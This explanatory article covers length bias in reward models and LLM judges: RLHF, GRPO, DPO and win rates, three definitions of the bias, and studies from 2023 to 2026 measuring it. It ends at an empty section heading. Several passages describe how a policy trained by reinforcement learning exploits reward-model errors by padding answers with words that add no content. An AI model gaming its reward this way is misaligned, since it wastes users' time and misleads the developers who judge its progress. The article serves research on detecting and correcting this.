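# Length Bias in Reward Models and LLM Judges

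## What reward models and LLM judges are, and how they are used

Reward models and LLM judges are automatic scorers of written answers. A reward model is trained on human or AI preferences to give an answer a single score, which developers then use as the target when they train a chatbot. An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to score an answer or choose the better of two, and is best known for ranking chatbots on benchmarks. Both replace human readers, who are slow and expensive. Many of these scorers have a length bias, meaning that their scores change with an answer's length even when its quality stays the same. The bias usually favors longer answers, but it can also favor shorter ones. When a new model scores higher than the old one, its developer therefore has to check whether the answers are better or only longer.

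### Tokens and preference pairs

A language model writes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the tokens so far, and the software draws one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. One special token ends the answer, so training that makes this token less probable makes answers longer.

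Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two answers and a label for the better one. Developers usually ask raters which answer they prefer, sometimes allowing a tie, according to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Labels can also come from other sources. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), an early study of length in this kind of training, used three datasets labelled in different ways. WebGPT has 19,600 examples with human labels on long answers to open questions. For Stack, the researchers used 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions on the StackExchange sites, where upvotes determine which answer is preferred. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, one of them under a prompt such as an instruction to be unhelpful, and the prompts determine the label. Average answer length ranged from 45 tokens in RLCD to 236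 in Stack.

### From preferences to a number

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into the probability that one item beats the other. Write r(x, A) for the reward of answer A to prompt x. Then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))]

Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(r(x, A)) gives the equivalent form 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = r(x, A) − r(x, B). If answer A has a reward of 2.0 and answer B has a reward of 1.0, then d is 1.0 and the probability that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%.

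To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model that already follows instructions and add a small layer that reads its internal state at the last token and outputs one number. They then adjust the weights to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's choice. In the example above, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, so training adjusts the weights most for pairs that the model gets wrong. Lambert (2025) notes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers commonly make only one pass over the data to avoid overfitting.

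This loss does not depend on why the rater chose A. If raters prefer the longer answer in most pairs, a model can lower its loss by giving longer answers higher scores, whatever else it learns about accuracy or clarity.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, which matters for measuring length bias. Adding any number b(x) to the reward of every answer to prompt x leaves the predicted preference unchanged. Rewards of 2.0 and 1.0 give 73%, and so do rewards of −3.0 and −4.0. The number b(x) can differ between prompts because each preference pair compares two answers to the same prompt. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) states that under Bradley-Terry, comparisons identify the reward only up to a shift that depends on the prompt alone. The preference data therefore support comparing rewards within a prompt but not across prompts. A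 trained network does output a definite reward for each answer, but the data provide no evidence about whether a 2.0 on a question about tax law means the same as a 2.0 on a request for a poem.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the procedure that made reward models important. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 set the standard recipe.

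1. Developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on good example answers, using the same next-token objective as in pretraining. The result is the supervised fine-tuned model, or SFT model, which answers questions where the pretrained model would only have continued the text.
2. They collect preference pairs and train a reward model on them. For InstructGPT raters ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and nine ranked answers already yield 36 pairs.
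3. They make a copy of the SFT model and train it by reinforcement learning. This copy is the policy. It writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update rule makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable and those of low-scoring answers less so. Then the loop starts again with fresh answers.

Left alone, the third step tends to exploit the reward model's errors, since the reward model only approximates what people want. Developers therefore keep the original SFT model frozen as a reference and charge the policy for moving away from it. The measure of the movement is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log[policy probability / SFT probability] over the policy's own answers. The quantity that training maximizes is then

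reward − β × KL divergence from the SFT model

where β sets the price. Singhal and colleagues used a β of 0.04 in their standard runs.

The optimal policy for this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the SFT model times exp(reward / β), so a small difference in reward can have a large effect. If the SFT model would write two answers equally often and the longer one scores 0.5 higher, the optimal policy with β at 0.1 writes the longer one about 148 times as often. Adding a constant to all rewards for the prompt changes nothing, because it multiplies every answer's weight by the same factor. Doubling all the rewards doesn't change the ranking of the answers but raises the ratio to about 22,000 to 1. So, as Lamparth and colleagues point out, two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can produce different policies. Real runs stop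 after a limited number of updates and may not get near this optimum, but they move towards it.

Two update rules recur in studies of length bias. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) was the usual choice in early RLHF. It trains an additional network, the value model, to predict at every token how much reward is still to come. The advantage is the reward the answer then received minus the value model's prediction. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the rest. To limit each step, it stops raising a token's probability once updates on the same batch have increased it by a set margin, say 20%.

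DeepSeekMath introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does not use a value model. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in an answer receives this advantage. The standard version also averages the loss over each answer's tokens, which can itself affect length. Because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, the arbitrary constant b(x) cancels here too.

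Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, can work without a learned reward model, and Lambert describes RLHF as now one part of a longer training process. RLHF is still used where no program can check the answer. In 2026 Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, with GRPO for 600 steps and scored its responses with the open reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B.

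### Best-of-n selection and DPO

A reward model can also improve answers without training the policy. In best-of-n selection, the policy writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Because the policy's weights don't change, best-of-n is a convenient way to test how a reward model affects length. If the selected answers are longer than the average candidate, the selection caused the difference. When developers also fine-tune the policy on the selected answers, the method is called rejection sampling.

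Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It starts from the optimum described above. Solving that expression for the reward gives β × log[policy probability / SFT probability] plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. Developers can compute the resulting loss from the preference pairs and the two models' probabilities. The loss falls as the policy favours the preferred answer over the rejected one more strongly relative to the SFT model. Training needs no sampling and no scorer. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) states that PPO with an explicit reward model can still outperform DPO when developers tune it carefully. DPO leaves no separate scorer to examine for length bias, and any skew towards long answers in the pairs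 acts on the policy directly.

### LLM judges and win rates

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of language models as judges. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question and two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it receives one answer and assigns a score. On MT-bench, the paper's benchmark of 80 two-turn questions, this score was out of ten. For mathematics and similar questions, either prompt could include a reference solution.

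In pairwise comparison, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so six chatbots make 15 pairings and twenty make 190. Single grades avoid this but may miss small differences between two answers, and they change more when the judge model is replaced. Pairwise verdicts also depend on the order of the answers. When the researchers presented two very similar answers in both orders, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%. To correct for this, they asked the judge twice, with the order reversed the second time, and counted a win only if the same answer won both times.

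These judges date from 2023, but the results explain why the method spread. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of first-turn MT-bench votes, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%. High agreement does not rule out a length bias, since the judge and the experts may share it. The standard tests of judges have the same limit. According to *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), these tests are still of the two traditional types, pairwise and single-rating, and pairwise tests check whether the judge gives the higher score to the answer that humans or GPT-4 preferred.

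The MT-bench prompt for pairwise judging, which Lambert reprints, tells the judge not to let length influence its verdict, but also to consider depth and level of detail. These usually take more words, so the prompt leaves unclear how much credit a longer answer should get.

Researchers usually summarize pairwise verdicts with a win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers one system's answer to another's. Two identical systems should each have a win rate of 50%. The win rate also depends on how ties are counted. Suppose systems A and B answer the same 500 prompts, and the judge prefers A on 280, prefers B on 150 and calls 70 a tie. A's win rate is 56% if only clear wins count, 63% if a tie counts as half a win, and 65% if ties are excluded. Readers therefore need to know which rule the researchers used to interpret a reported gain of a few points. With more than two systems,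 Zheng and colleagues report each system's average win rate against all the others.

The two kinds of scorer overlap. Many developers now use LLM judges to label preference pairs, and training on those labels can pass a judge's bias toward longer responses to a reward model or, through DPO, directly to a policy.

### The same answer at two lengths

Suppose someone asks how to boil an egg until the yolk is firm. A concise answer is "Boil it for ten minutes, then put it in cold water." A padded answer is "Boiling an egg is a common kitchen task, and many people wonder how long it takes. To get a firm yolk, boil the egg for ten minutes. After ten minutes of boiling, the yolk will be firm. Then put the egg in cold water." The padded answer has 44 words to the concise one's 11 but teaches the cook nothing more, so a scorer that rates it higher is rewarding padding.

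Most real cases are harder to judge. Lambert presents two answers to a question about sleeping better. One is a single sentence on regular hours, caffeine and a dark room. The other is a formatted list that also covers morning light and when to see a clinician. The longer answer may deserve a higher score, so giving it one does not by itself show that a scorer is biased.

Training amplifies even a slight preference for the padded egg answer. If the reward model scores the concise version 1.0 and the padded version 1.4, the Bradley-Terry model implies a 60% chance that a rater would prefer the padded one. In a GRPO group with two answers of each kind, the mean reward is 1.2 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the padded answers get an advantage of +1 and the concise ones −1. A gap of only 0.04 would give the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Repeated updates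 make padding more probable on every prompt where the reward model has the same preference.

A biased benchmark distorts comparisons between models, though it doesn't change their weights. A chatbot with longer answers can overtake a better one, and developers who choose between versions by win rate will keep the wordier one. If the reward model and the judge both favour length, training lengthens the answers and the benchmark then counts the added length as an improvement. Singhal and colleagues evaluated their own policies partly by having twelve simulated "annotators", built by prompting OpenAI models, choose between two answers on 500 held-out examples per task. They warned that the resulting win rate might itself be biased towards length, so they relied more on their other measurements.

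## When a preference for longer answers counts as a bias

Anyone who measures a scorer's preference for longer answers needs a standard that separates credit for content from credit for length. Researchers have used three such standards, and the same scorer can pass one and fail another.

### Three definitions

Under the correlation definition, a scorer is biased if its scores rise or fall with length across a set of answers. Checking this requires only the scores and word counts. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), an early study of length bias in RLHF, plotted reward against length for 4,000 answers from an SFT model and found a strong correlation. The paper considers this contrary to human intent, since length alone should not decide how helpful or harmless an answer is. The premise is reasonable, but the same correlation would appear if the longer answers were more helpful and the reward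 model responded only to helpfulness.

Under the equal-quality definition, a scorer is biased if its scores depend on length among answers of the same quality. This is length bias in the strict sense. Checking for it requires a measure of quality that does not come from the scorer, such as an answer key that shows two answers are both correct.

Under the lengthening definition, a scorer is biased if its score for an answer changes when a researcher adds words but no content.

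In symbols, let r be the score, L the length and q the quality of an answer A to prompt x, let A⁺ be the lengthened version of A, and let E stand for an average. A scorer is then biased if

- correlation: corr(r, L) ≠ 0
- equal quality: E[r | x, q, L] varies with L
- lengthening: E[r(x, A⁺) − r(x, A)] ≠ 0

A hypothetical scorer for how-to questions shows where the definitions differ. It gives one point for each useful step and ignores everything else. If answers with one, two and three steps have 20, 40 and 60 words, score and length correlate perfectly, but padding the two-step answer to 60 words leaves its score at 2.

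Suppose a scorer starts from a fair grade and adds 0.01 points per word. In one sample, the short answers have 50 words and deserve a 2, while the long ones have 150 words and deserve a 1 because they contain errors. Every answer gets 2.5, so the scores show no trend with length, but adding 100 words of filler to any answer would still raise its score by a full point.

A format-sensitive scorer adds a point for headings and lists, which longer answers use more often. Among equally good answers, the longer ones tend to score higher, although adding plain sentences to an answer does not change its score.

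| Scorer | Correlation | Equal quality | Lengthening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-counting | biased | not biased | not biased |
| Word-counting | not biased | biased | biased |
| Format-sensitive | biased | biased | not biased |

The lengthening definition comes closest to capturing whether length itself causes the higher score, but it is hard to apply because rewriting an answer usually changes other things too. *RATE* (2024) estimates how much an attribute affects reward by rewriting an answer twice and comparing the two rewrites. In one example, the attribute is whether a text begins with a vowel. The original does, but it contains typos and gets a reward of −7.6. The first rewrite changes the opening but also corrects the typos, and gets −5.6. The second restores the vowel and still gets −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would attribute the 2.0-point difference to the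 opening letter, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero. In tests where the true effects were known, RATE recovered them and estimates from a single rewrite did not. A researcher who asks a language model to lengthen an answer faces the same problem, and can deal with it by comparing the longer version with one that the model has shortened again.

Padding can also make an answer worse, because readers lose time on a paragraph that repeats the one before. A scorer that gives the padded version a lower score may therefore be right, and the lengthening test gives clear evidence of a bias only when the padded version scores higher.

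### When a feature is spurious

Lamparth and colleagues formalize the idea behind the equal-quality definition in terms of the true reward, the actual quality that a reward model is meant to approximate. Researchers first choose a collection of answers to examine, called the audit distribution, and a list of measurable features, such as length, flattery and expressed confidence. Length is spurious if, among answers that share a prompt and match on all the other listed features, knowing the length does not change the expected true reward. Otherwise length is structurally relevant. A scorer is biased if its scores depend on length when length is spurious.

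Whether length counts as spurious can depend on the collection of answer pairs and on the researchers' list of qualities. Length is spurious in a collection of pairs like the concise and padded egg answers, but structurally relevant in a collection of pairs like the two answers about sleeping better, where the longer one gives more advice. If the researchers add completeness to their list, length can become spurious again, because the answers being compared are then equally complete. Lamparth and colleagues expect their definition to class length as structurally relevant in most cases, since it contributes to quality through comprehensiveness. Length is also indirectly connected to quality through hedging, flattery and the extra words models produce when uncertain.

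The definition assumes that answers can differ in one feature while matching on the rest. Lamparth and colleagues point out that this fails for features that count items in the text, since a very short answer has no room for twenty exclamation marks or ten steps. They add that preference data is not enough to fully identify which features are spurious, and that a developer who tries to remove a feature's influence has in effect already declared that feature spurious.

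### Four hard cases

The definitions are easy to apply when a question has a one-fact answer. "Canberra" fully answers "What is the capital of Australia?" In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) collected 304 prompts for which a brief reply is enough and wrote a minimal sufficient answer for each, the shortest that is still correct, clear and sufficient. A chatbot's excess length is its character count minus that of the minimal answer, or zero if its answer is shorter. They explain that without this baseline, the measure would mix necessary content with surplus text. A correct 208-character reply to the question about Australia is therefore 200 characters too long. If a scorer prefers that reply to "Canberra", both the equal-quality and the lengthening definition count the preference as a bias.

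A how-to request is a harder case because additional steps are content. The same difficulty arises in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), which scores answers against a rubric, so a longer answer has more chances to meet the criteria. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max for concise, default and detailed answers to 406 clinical scenarios. Median answer length grew from about 500 to 1,900 characters for DeepSeek and from about 820 to 2,500 for Qwen, and both models' scores rose. The researchers acknowledge that the instruction changed content as well as length, so the rise in scores combines the two effects. The rise meets the correlation definition of bias, but whether it meets the other definitions depends on which of the additional findings a clinician needed.

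If a user asks for a summary of at most 50 words, an 80-word summary fails the request however good it is otherwise, so it can't be equal in every respect to one that meets the limit. A sharp drop in score above 50 words is therefore correct, even though it makes scores correlate negatively with length. The equal-quality definition still works for comparing summaries of 30 and 45 words, since both meet the limit.

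A user with a mathematics problem may want only the result or may want to learn the method. If only the result matters, developers can check correctness first and then rank the correct answers by length. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) describes such a reward for easy problems. It compares each correct solution with the average length of the correct solutions in its group and rewards shorter ones more. Training the 1.5-billion-parameter model DeepScaleR this way shortened its solutions considerably with little loss of performance. The same reward would be wrong for a tutor, because a student who asks how to solve an equation needs the steps, and two solutions with the same final line can differ in quality. A preference for longer answers is clearly a bias when it favors a wrong answer over a right one. Borisov and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chiang and Lee that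 used questions already containing their own answer. GPT-4 often preferred long answers with needless calculations, even when the long answer was wrong and the short one right.

### The information-mass account

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that judges favor longer answers mainly because they contain more information. They assume that the quality a judge perceives is proportional to the sum of desirability and information mass. Desirability is the probability that the judge accepts the answer. It depends on properties such as correctness, consistency and freedom from toxic language, and is defined as independent of length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer given the prompt. They measure it by conditional entropy, which is roughly how much of the answer is unpredictable to someone who knows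 the prompt.

The experiments used the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark. A GPT-4 preview from November 2023 wrote the default answers and judged the comparisons, with a baseline win rate of 50%. To vary desirability, the experiments replaced each default answer with three copies of itself, which tripled the length without adding information. The win rate fell below 50%. It also fell well below 50% for answers written to be verbose, with broad and unrelated details, at similar entropy. To vary information mass, the experiments requested concise or detailed answers. The concise answers won 16.0% of comparisons and the detailed ones won 65.8%. Human raters also tended to prefer the detailed answers.

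They also had GPT-4 answer every instruction within five different word ranges and compared the results with its default answers, which average 364 words.

| Requested words | Mean words | Entropy per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 0.506 | 20.7% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 0.576 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 0.605 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 0.622 | 71.2% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 0.635 | 67.0% |

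Between the last two ranges, the answers grow by about 200 words, entropy hardly rises, and the win rate falls. A judge that rewarded only word count would not produce this result. Hu and colleagues attribute the fall to lower desirability, for example because very long answers can be inconsistent. This explanation is plausible but hard to reconcile with their definition of desirability as independent of length.

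The experiments show that this judge did not reward blatant repetition or irrelevance. They leave open whether it rewarded information or length in ordinary answers, because the two rise together in all five ranges. Another limitation is that entropy measures how much information an answer contains, and a reader may need only part of it.

Hu and colleagues had ten widely used reward models score concise, default and detailed GPT-4 answers. All ten scored the detailed answers highest on average and the concise ones lowest. The paper presents this as evidence of length bias, although it had treated the judge's preference for detailed answers as evidence that information improves quality. The reward models are biased under the correlation definition, but the result is inconclusive under the equal-quality definition because the detailed answers may have been better.

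### Prompts on which annotators prefer the longer answer

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that how much length should count depends on the prompt. Someone who asks for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old typically wants a fuller answer, so the paper calls that prompt length-sensitive. It calls a prompt asking what makes garlic spicy length-neutral, because the user wants a direct answer. Their reward model, ALBM, scores quality and length separately, then adds the two scores using a weight for length that it predicts from the prompt.

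They trained it on WebGPT and compared it with a standard reward model and two debiased ones. They trained one of the debiased models on pairs balanced by length. The other, Odin, learns separate length and quality scores and discards the length score.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors where annotators chose the longer answer | Errors where annotators chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
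| Standard | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Length-balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| Odin | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

The standard reward model is right less than half the time on pairs where annotators chose the shorter answer. Removing the influence of length corrects much of this but loses more accuracy on the other pairs than it gains, which Bu and colleagues call overcorrection. The policies they trained show a similar pattern. GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the ALBM policy to the standard one in 37% of comparisons and the standard one in 28%. On length-sensitive data, the Odin policy lost to the standard one, 26% to 40%. But GPT-4o may also favor longer answers, and the standard policy's answers averaged 261 tokens, compared with 206 for Odin's.

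These results test the distinction between kinds of prompt only indirectly, because Bu and colleagues classified each pair by its outcome. They called a pair length-neutral if the annotator had chosen the shorter answer and length-sensitive otherwise. But an annotator may choose a longer answer because the shorter one is false, and the same prompt can yield pairs of both kinds. Their comparison of Reddit questions about academia, cooking, baking and legal advice avoids this problem. They lengthened the preferred answers and shortened the rejected ones, then did the reverse, and took the difference in accuracy as the reward model's reliance on length. Across subjects, ALBM's reliance on length tracked the correlation between human ratings and length more closely than the standard model's or Odin's did.

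A 2026 experiment by Lamparth and colleagues also shows that suppressing length can make answers worse. Their GRPO runs penalized answers in proportion to the number of tokens. At the strongest setting, mean answer length fell from 204 tokens to 170. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, but accuracy on the open-ended questions of TriviaQA fell from 56% to 41%. The policy also expressed more confidence. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the penalty redirected the training towards confident wording, so the experiment does not establish that accuracy fell because the 34 lost tokens had contained the correct facts.

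### Informative on average and informative in each case

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, interpret the same kind of accuracy loss differently, as a result of the model no longer using length as a shortcut. In their data from Anthropic, annotators chose the longer answer in 58% of pairs. A program that only counts words would get all of these pairs right, so high accuracy on them is weak evidence that a reward model recognizes quality. Their debiased model, built on Qwen2.5-7B, was less accurate than the standard one on these pairs (73.6% against 80.7%) but more accurate on pairs where annotators chose the shorter answer (65.7% against 56.9%). Overall accuracy barely changed, from 70.1% to 69.8%.

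If the longer answer is better in 58% of pairs, someone who has seen only the word counts should bet on the longer one. Length predicts quality because longer answers often contain more of what the user needs. A reader who checks both answers for that directly learns nothing more from the word counts, so if they find the answers equally good, they have no reason to prefer the longer one.

No reward model checks an answer's content perfectly, though. If it often misses what an answer contains, length is useful additional evidence about which of two existing answers an annotator chose, and ignoring length can reduce accuracy, as it did for Odin. This justification for rewarding length is weaker when the reward is used to train a policy. Longer answers in preference data often contain more useful content, but a policy rewarded for length can write longer answers without adding any, and the statistical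 link that justified the bonus then no longer holds. In Lamparth and colleagues' terms, a relationship on the audit distribution need not hold for the answers that the trained policy writes.

The remaining disagreement is about whether annotators' choices define quality. Bu and colleagues treat those choices as the target, so a reward model should reproduce any preference for length that the annotators have. Zhao and colleagues think raters favor length too much, but they concede that people may value detail and that some users ask for long answers. If raters do overvalue length, measuring quality by their ratings hides the bias, because a long answer and a short one with equal ratings are then not equally good. Answer keys avoid this problem but measure only correctness.

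### Choosing a definition by use

The lengthening definition matters most for a reward model used as a training target, because the policy can add words at will. The equal-quality definition is right for a judge that ranks finished chatbots, since two equally good systems should get the same score regardless of the length and formatting of their answers. A model that only predicts which existing answer people will choose can use length as evidence, and the correlation between length and its predictions should match the correlation between length and human choices on the same kind of prompt.

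The correlation definition is otherwise useful only for screening. A strong correlation between length and score is a reason to run the other tests, but a correlation of zero does not show that a scorer is unbiased, because the scorer's preference for length can be hidden if the longer answers are worse. When the prompt sets a length, the tester should first check which answers comply and then compare only those.

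## Measuring the correlation between reward and token count

The quickest screening test for length bias is to correlate a reward model's scores with the lengths of the answers.

1. Choose several hundred prompts like those in the planned training run.
2. Sample several answers to each prompt from the SFT model or the policy.
3. Score every answer with the reward model and count its tokens.
4. Compute the pooled correlation and the within-prompt correlation.
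5. Sort the answers into buckets by length and plot the mean reward of each bucket.

In symbols, let L_ij and r_ij be the length and reward of answer j to prompt i, and let N be the number of prompts. Then

- pooled correlation = corr(L_ij, r_ij), taken over all i and j together
- within-prompt correlation = (1/N) Σ_i corr(L_ij, r_ij), with each correlation taken over j

The correlation between reward and token count can be measured with Pearson's or Spearman's coefficient, both of which range from −1 to 1. Pearson's measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Spearman's replaces each value with its rank, so it equals 1 whenever reward always rises with length.

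The correlation for a single prompt is noisier when fewer answers are sampled. With eight answers per prompt, the number Singhal and colleagues drew, it has a standard deviation of about 0.38 even if length and reward are unrelated, so one can learn almost nothing from a single prompt. Averaging over 500 prompts reduces the standard deviation to about 0.02.

### Why the two correlations can disagree

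Suppose a policy writes three answers to each of three prompts, and a reward model scores them as follows. The last column shows the same rewards with 4 subtracted for the second prompt and 8 for the third.

| Prompt | Words per answer | Rewards | Shifted rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a word into French | 10, 20, 30 | 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 | 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 |
| Explain how to reset a router | 110, 120, 130 | 3.2, 3.0, 2.8 | −0.8, −1.0, −1.2 |
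| Compare two pension plans | 210, 220, 230 | 5.2, 5.0, 4.8 | −2.8, −3.0, −3.2 |

For the original rewards, the Pearson correlation within every prompt is −1, because each extra word lowers the reward by 0.02 points. Best-of-n selection with this reward model would therefore always pick the shortest answer. The pooled correlation is +0.98, which could be mistaken for an extreme preference for long answers.

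The pooled correlation is high because the pension prompt gets longer answers and higher rewards than the translation prompt. The pooled covariance is the sum of two parts:

Cov(L, r) = average covariance within prompts + covariance of the prompts' mean lengths and mean rewards

In the example, the products of the deviations add up to −12 within prompts and +1,200 between prompts, so the differences between prompts far outweigh the differences between answers to the same prompt.

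Preference data do not determine those differences in mean reward, because the constant b(x) for each prompt is arbitrary. The shifted rewards in the table imply the same preferences as the original ones, yet their pooled correlation is −1.00. Subtracting 2 and 4 instead of 4 and 8 gives −0.10. The within-prompt correlation is −1 in all three versions. Lamparth and colleagues note the same defect in their linear measure of how much a reward relies on a feature, and give a version that such shifts do not affect.

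GRPO and best-of-n selection compare the scores of answers to the same prompt, so the within-prompt correlation is the relevant one for them. The pooled correlation matters when a developer compares scores across prompts, for example by keeping every training example that scores above a fixed threshold.

### Units, curves and averages

Token counts depend on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Code and some languages take more tokens per character than English prose, so a correlation pooled across these kinds of text can change when length is measured in characters instead of tokens. Tokens are the natural unit for studying training, since the policy writes one token at a time, but characters are better for comparing answers from models with different tokenizers.

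*Loose lips sink ships*, like some other studies, plots reward against the logarithm of length, so going from 50 to 100 tokens counts as much as going from 200 to 400. Taking logarithms changes Pearson's coefficient but not Spearman's, because it doesn't change the ranks.

Neither coefficient can detect a preference for medium length. If answers of 50, 100, 150, 200 and 250 tokens score 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1, both coefficients are zero, although length completely determines the reward. The bucket plot shows this pattern, but it usually pools the prompts, so it can rise because of differences between them. Subtracting each prompt's mean length and mean reward before plotting prevents this.

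A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the effect. A reward model that adds 0.001 points per token and one that adds 0.1 can have the same correlation, but the second gives a policy a much stronger incentive to write longer responses, because training subtracts the KL penalty from the actual number of points. The tester should report the slope as well, in points per 100 tokens.

Averaging over prompts hides variation. A reward model with a correlation of +0.5 on half the prompts and −0.5 on the other half has an average within-prompt correlation of zero. The average also gives a prompt whose answers are all nearly the same length the same weight as any other, though its coefficient is mostly noise. A limit on answer length can also distort the result. Singhal and colleagues, for example, capped their samples at 256 tokens. Answers that hit such a cap are among the longest, but they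 may score low because they are unfinished, so it is safer to leave them out.

### Measurements from 2023

Singhal and colleagues trained reward models on three datasets, using the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, and measured the within-prompt Pearson correlation between reward and token count. The correlation was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. At 0.72, a linear fit on length accounts for about half of the variation in reward. Differences between prompts cannot explain these correlations, because they were measured within prompts. Reward also rose with length on all three datasets when plotted in 20-token buckets.

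They then changed the training data in three ways. The first, length balancing, removed pairs until the preferred answer was longer by a given amount as often as it was shorter by that amount. The second kept only the pairs on which an earlier reward model had been least confident, about half of the total. The third added pairs in which the rejected answer came from a different prompt. The table gives the correlation, with the reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs in brackets.

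| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.72 (61.5%) | 0.55 (70%) | 0.67 (80%) |
| Length-balanced | −0.13 (52.6%) | −0.09 (61.9%) | 0.62 (73.1%) |
| Low-confidence pairs | 0.67 (58.8%) | 0.31 (59.5%) | 0.57 (77.2%) |
| Mismatched answers added | 0.35 (62.5%) | 0.37 (72.6%) | 0.43 (80%) |

The length-balanced WebGPT model has a correlation close to zero, but its accuracy is barely better than guessing. A program that assigned rewards at random would also have a correlation of zero on average. A low correlation is therefore good only if the reward model still gives better answers higher rewards, so testers should always report accuracy alongside it. Adding mismatched answers reduced the correlation less than length balancing did on WebGPT and Stack, but it did not lower accuracy on any dataset.

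The sign of the correlation depends on what the raters were judging. Singhal and colleagues also trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness data, and the within-prompt correlation between its reward and token count was about −0.3. They consider this unsurprising, since short replies, such as refusals, are often harmless.

*Loose lips sink ships* used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. It reports a strong correlation between reward and token count, but its scatter plot pools answers to different prompts. The correlation could therefore reflect a preference for longer answers to the same prompt, differences between prompts, or both. The plot is much flatter for the paper's debiased reward model, which is trained alongside a smaller model meant to capture the effect of length.

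### Five reward models measured in 2026

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five open reward models. OpenAssistant released one of them, DeBERTa, in 2023. The other four, one from the Allen Institute for AI and three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, are newer and score much higher on benchmarks. Their developers curated the training data to prevent a preference for verbose answers.

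The pooled figures below are Spearman correlations on RewardBench 2, a test set with one preferred answer and one or more rejected answers per prompt. The within-prompt figures are Pearson correlations among 64 answers that Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chatbot, generated for each prompt. Those prompts come from AlpacaEval and from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

| Reward model | Pooled, RewardBench 2 | Within-prompt, AlpacaEval | Within-prompt, GSM8K |
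|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.611 | 0.168 | 0.297 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.369 | −0.061 | 0.030 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.267 | 0.134 | 0.022 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.296 | 0.065 | −0.005 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.465 | 0.088 | −0.024 |

All five pooled correlations are clearly positive, while the within-prompt correlations of the newer models are close to zero. The columns use different answers and different coefficients, so pooling doesn't explain the whole gap between them. The gap is still a reason not to call a reward model biased based on its pooled correlation alone. AllenAI-Llama-8B, for example, has a pooled correlation of 0.369 but slightly prefers shorter answers within AlpacaEval prompts.

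The within-prompt figures are also far below the 2023 figures of 0.55 to 0.72. Better training data may explain part of the difference, but even DeBERTa, a model from that year, reaches only 0.168 and 0.297. Some of the drop therefore probably comes from the prompts and the model that wrote the answers.

These reward models can be biased about length even when the correlation is near zero. In a controlled test on GSM8K, the four newer models chose a correct answer over a wrong one less often when the correct answer was verbose. Fein and colleagues used such examples to build a correction. They averaged the reward model's internal state separately over verbose and concise correct answers, took the difference as a direction that represents length, and removed the component along this direction before the model computed its reward. On RewardBench 2, the correction cut DeBERTa's pooled correlation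 from 0.611 to 0.067 but raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's from 0.369 to 0.441. Fein and colleagues count both changes as improvements, because DeBERTa had favored verbose answers and AllenAI-Llama-8B had penalized them. A pooled correlation of zero is therefore not the right target for every reward model.

### A calibration that worked only on pooled data

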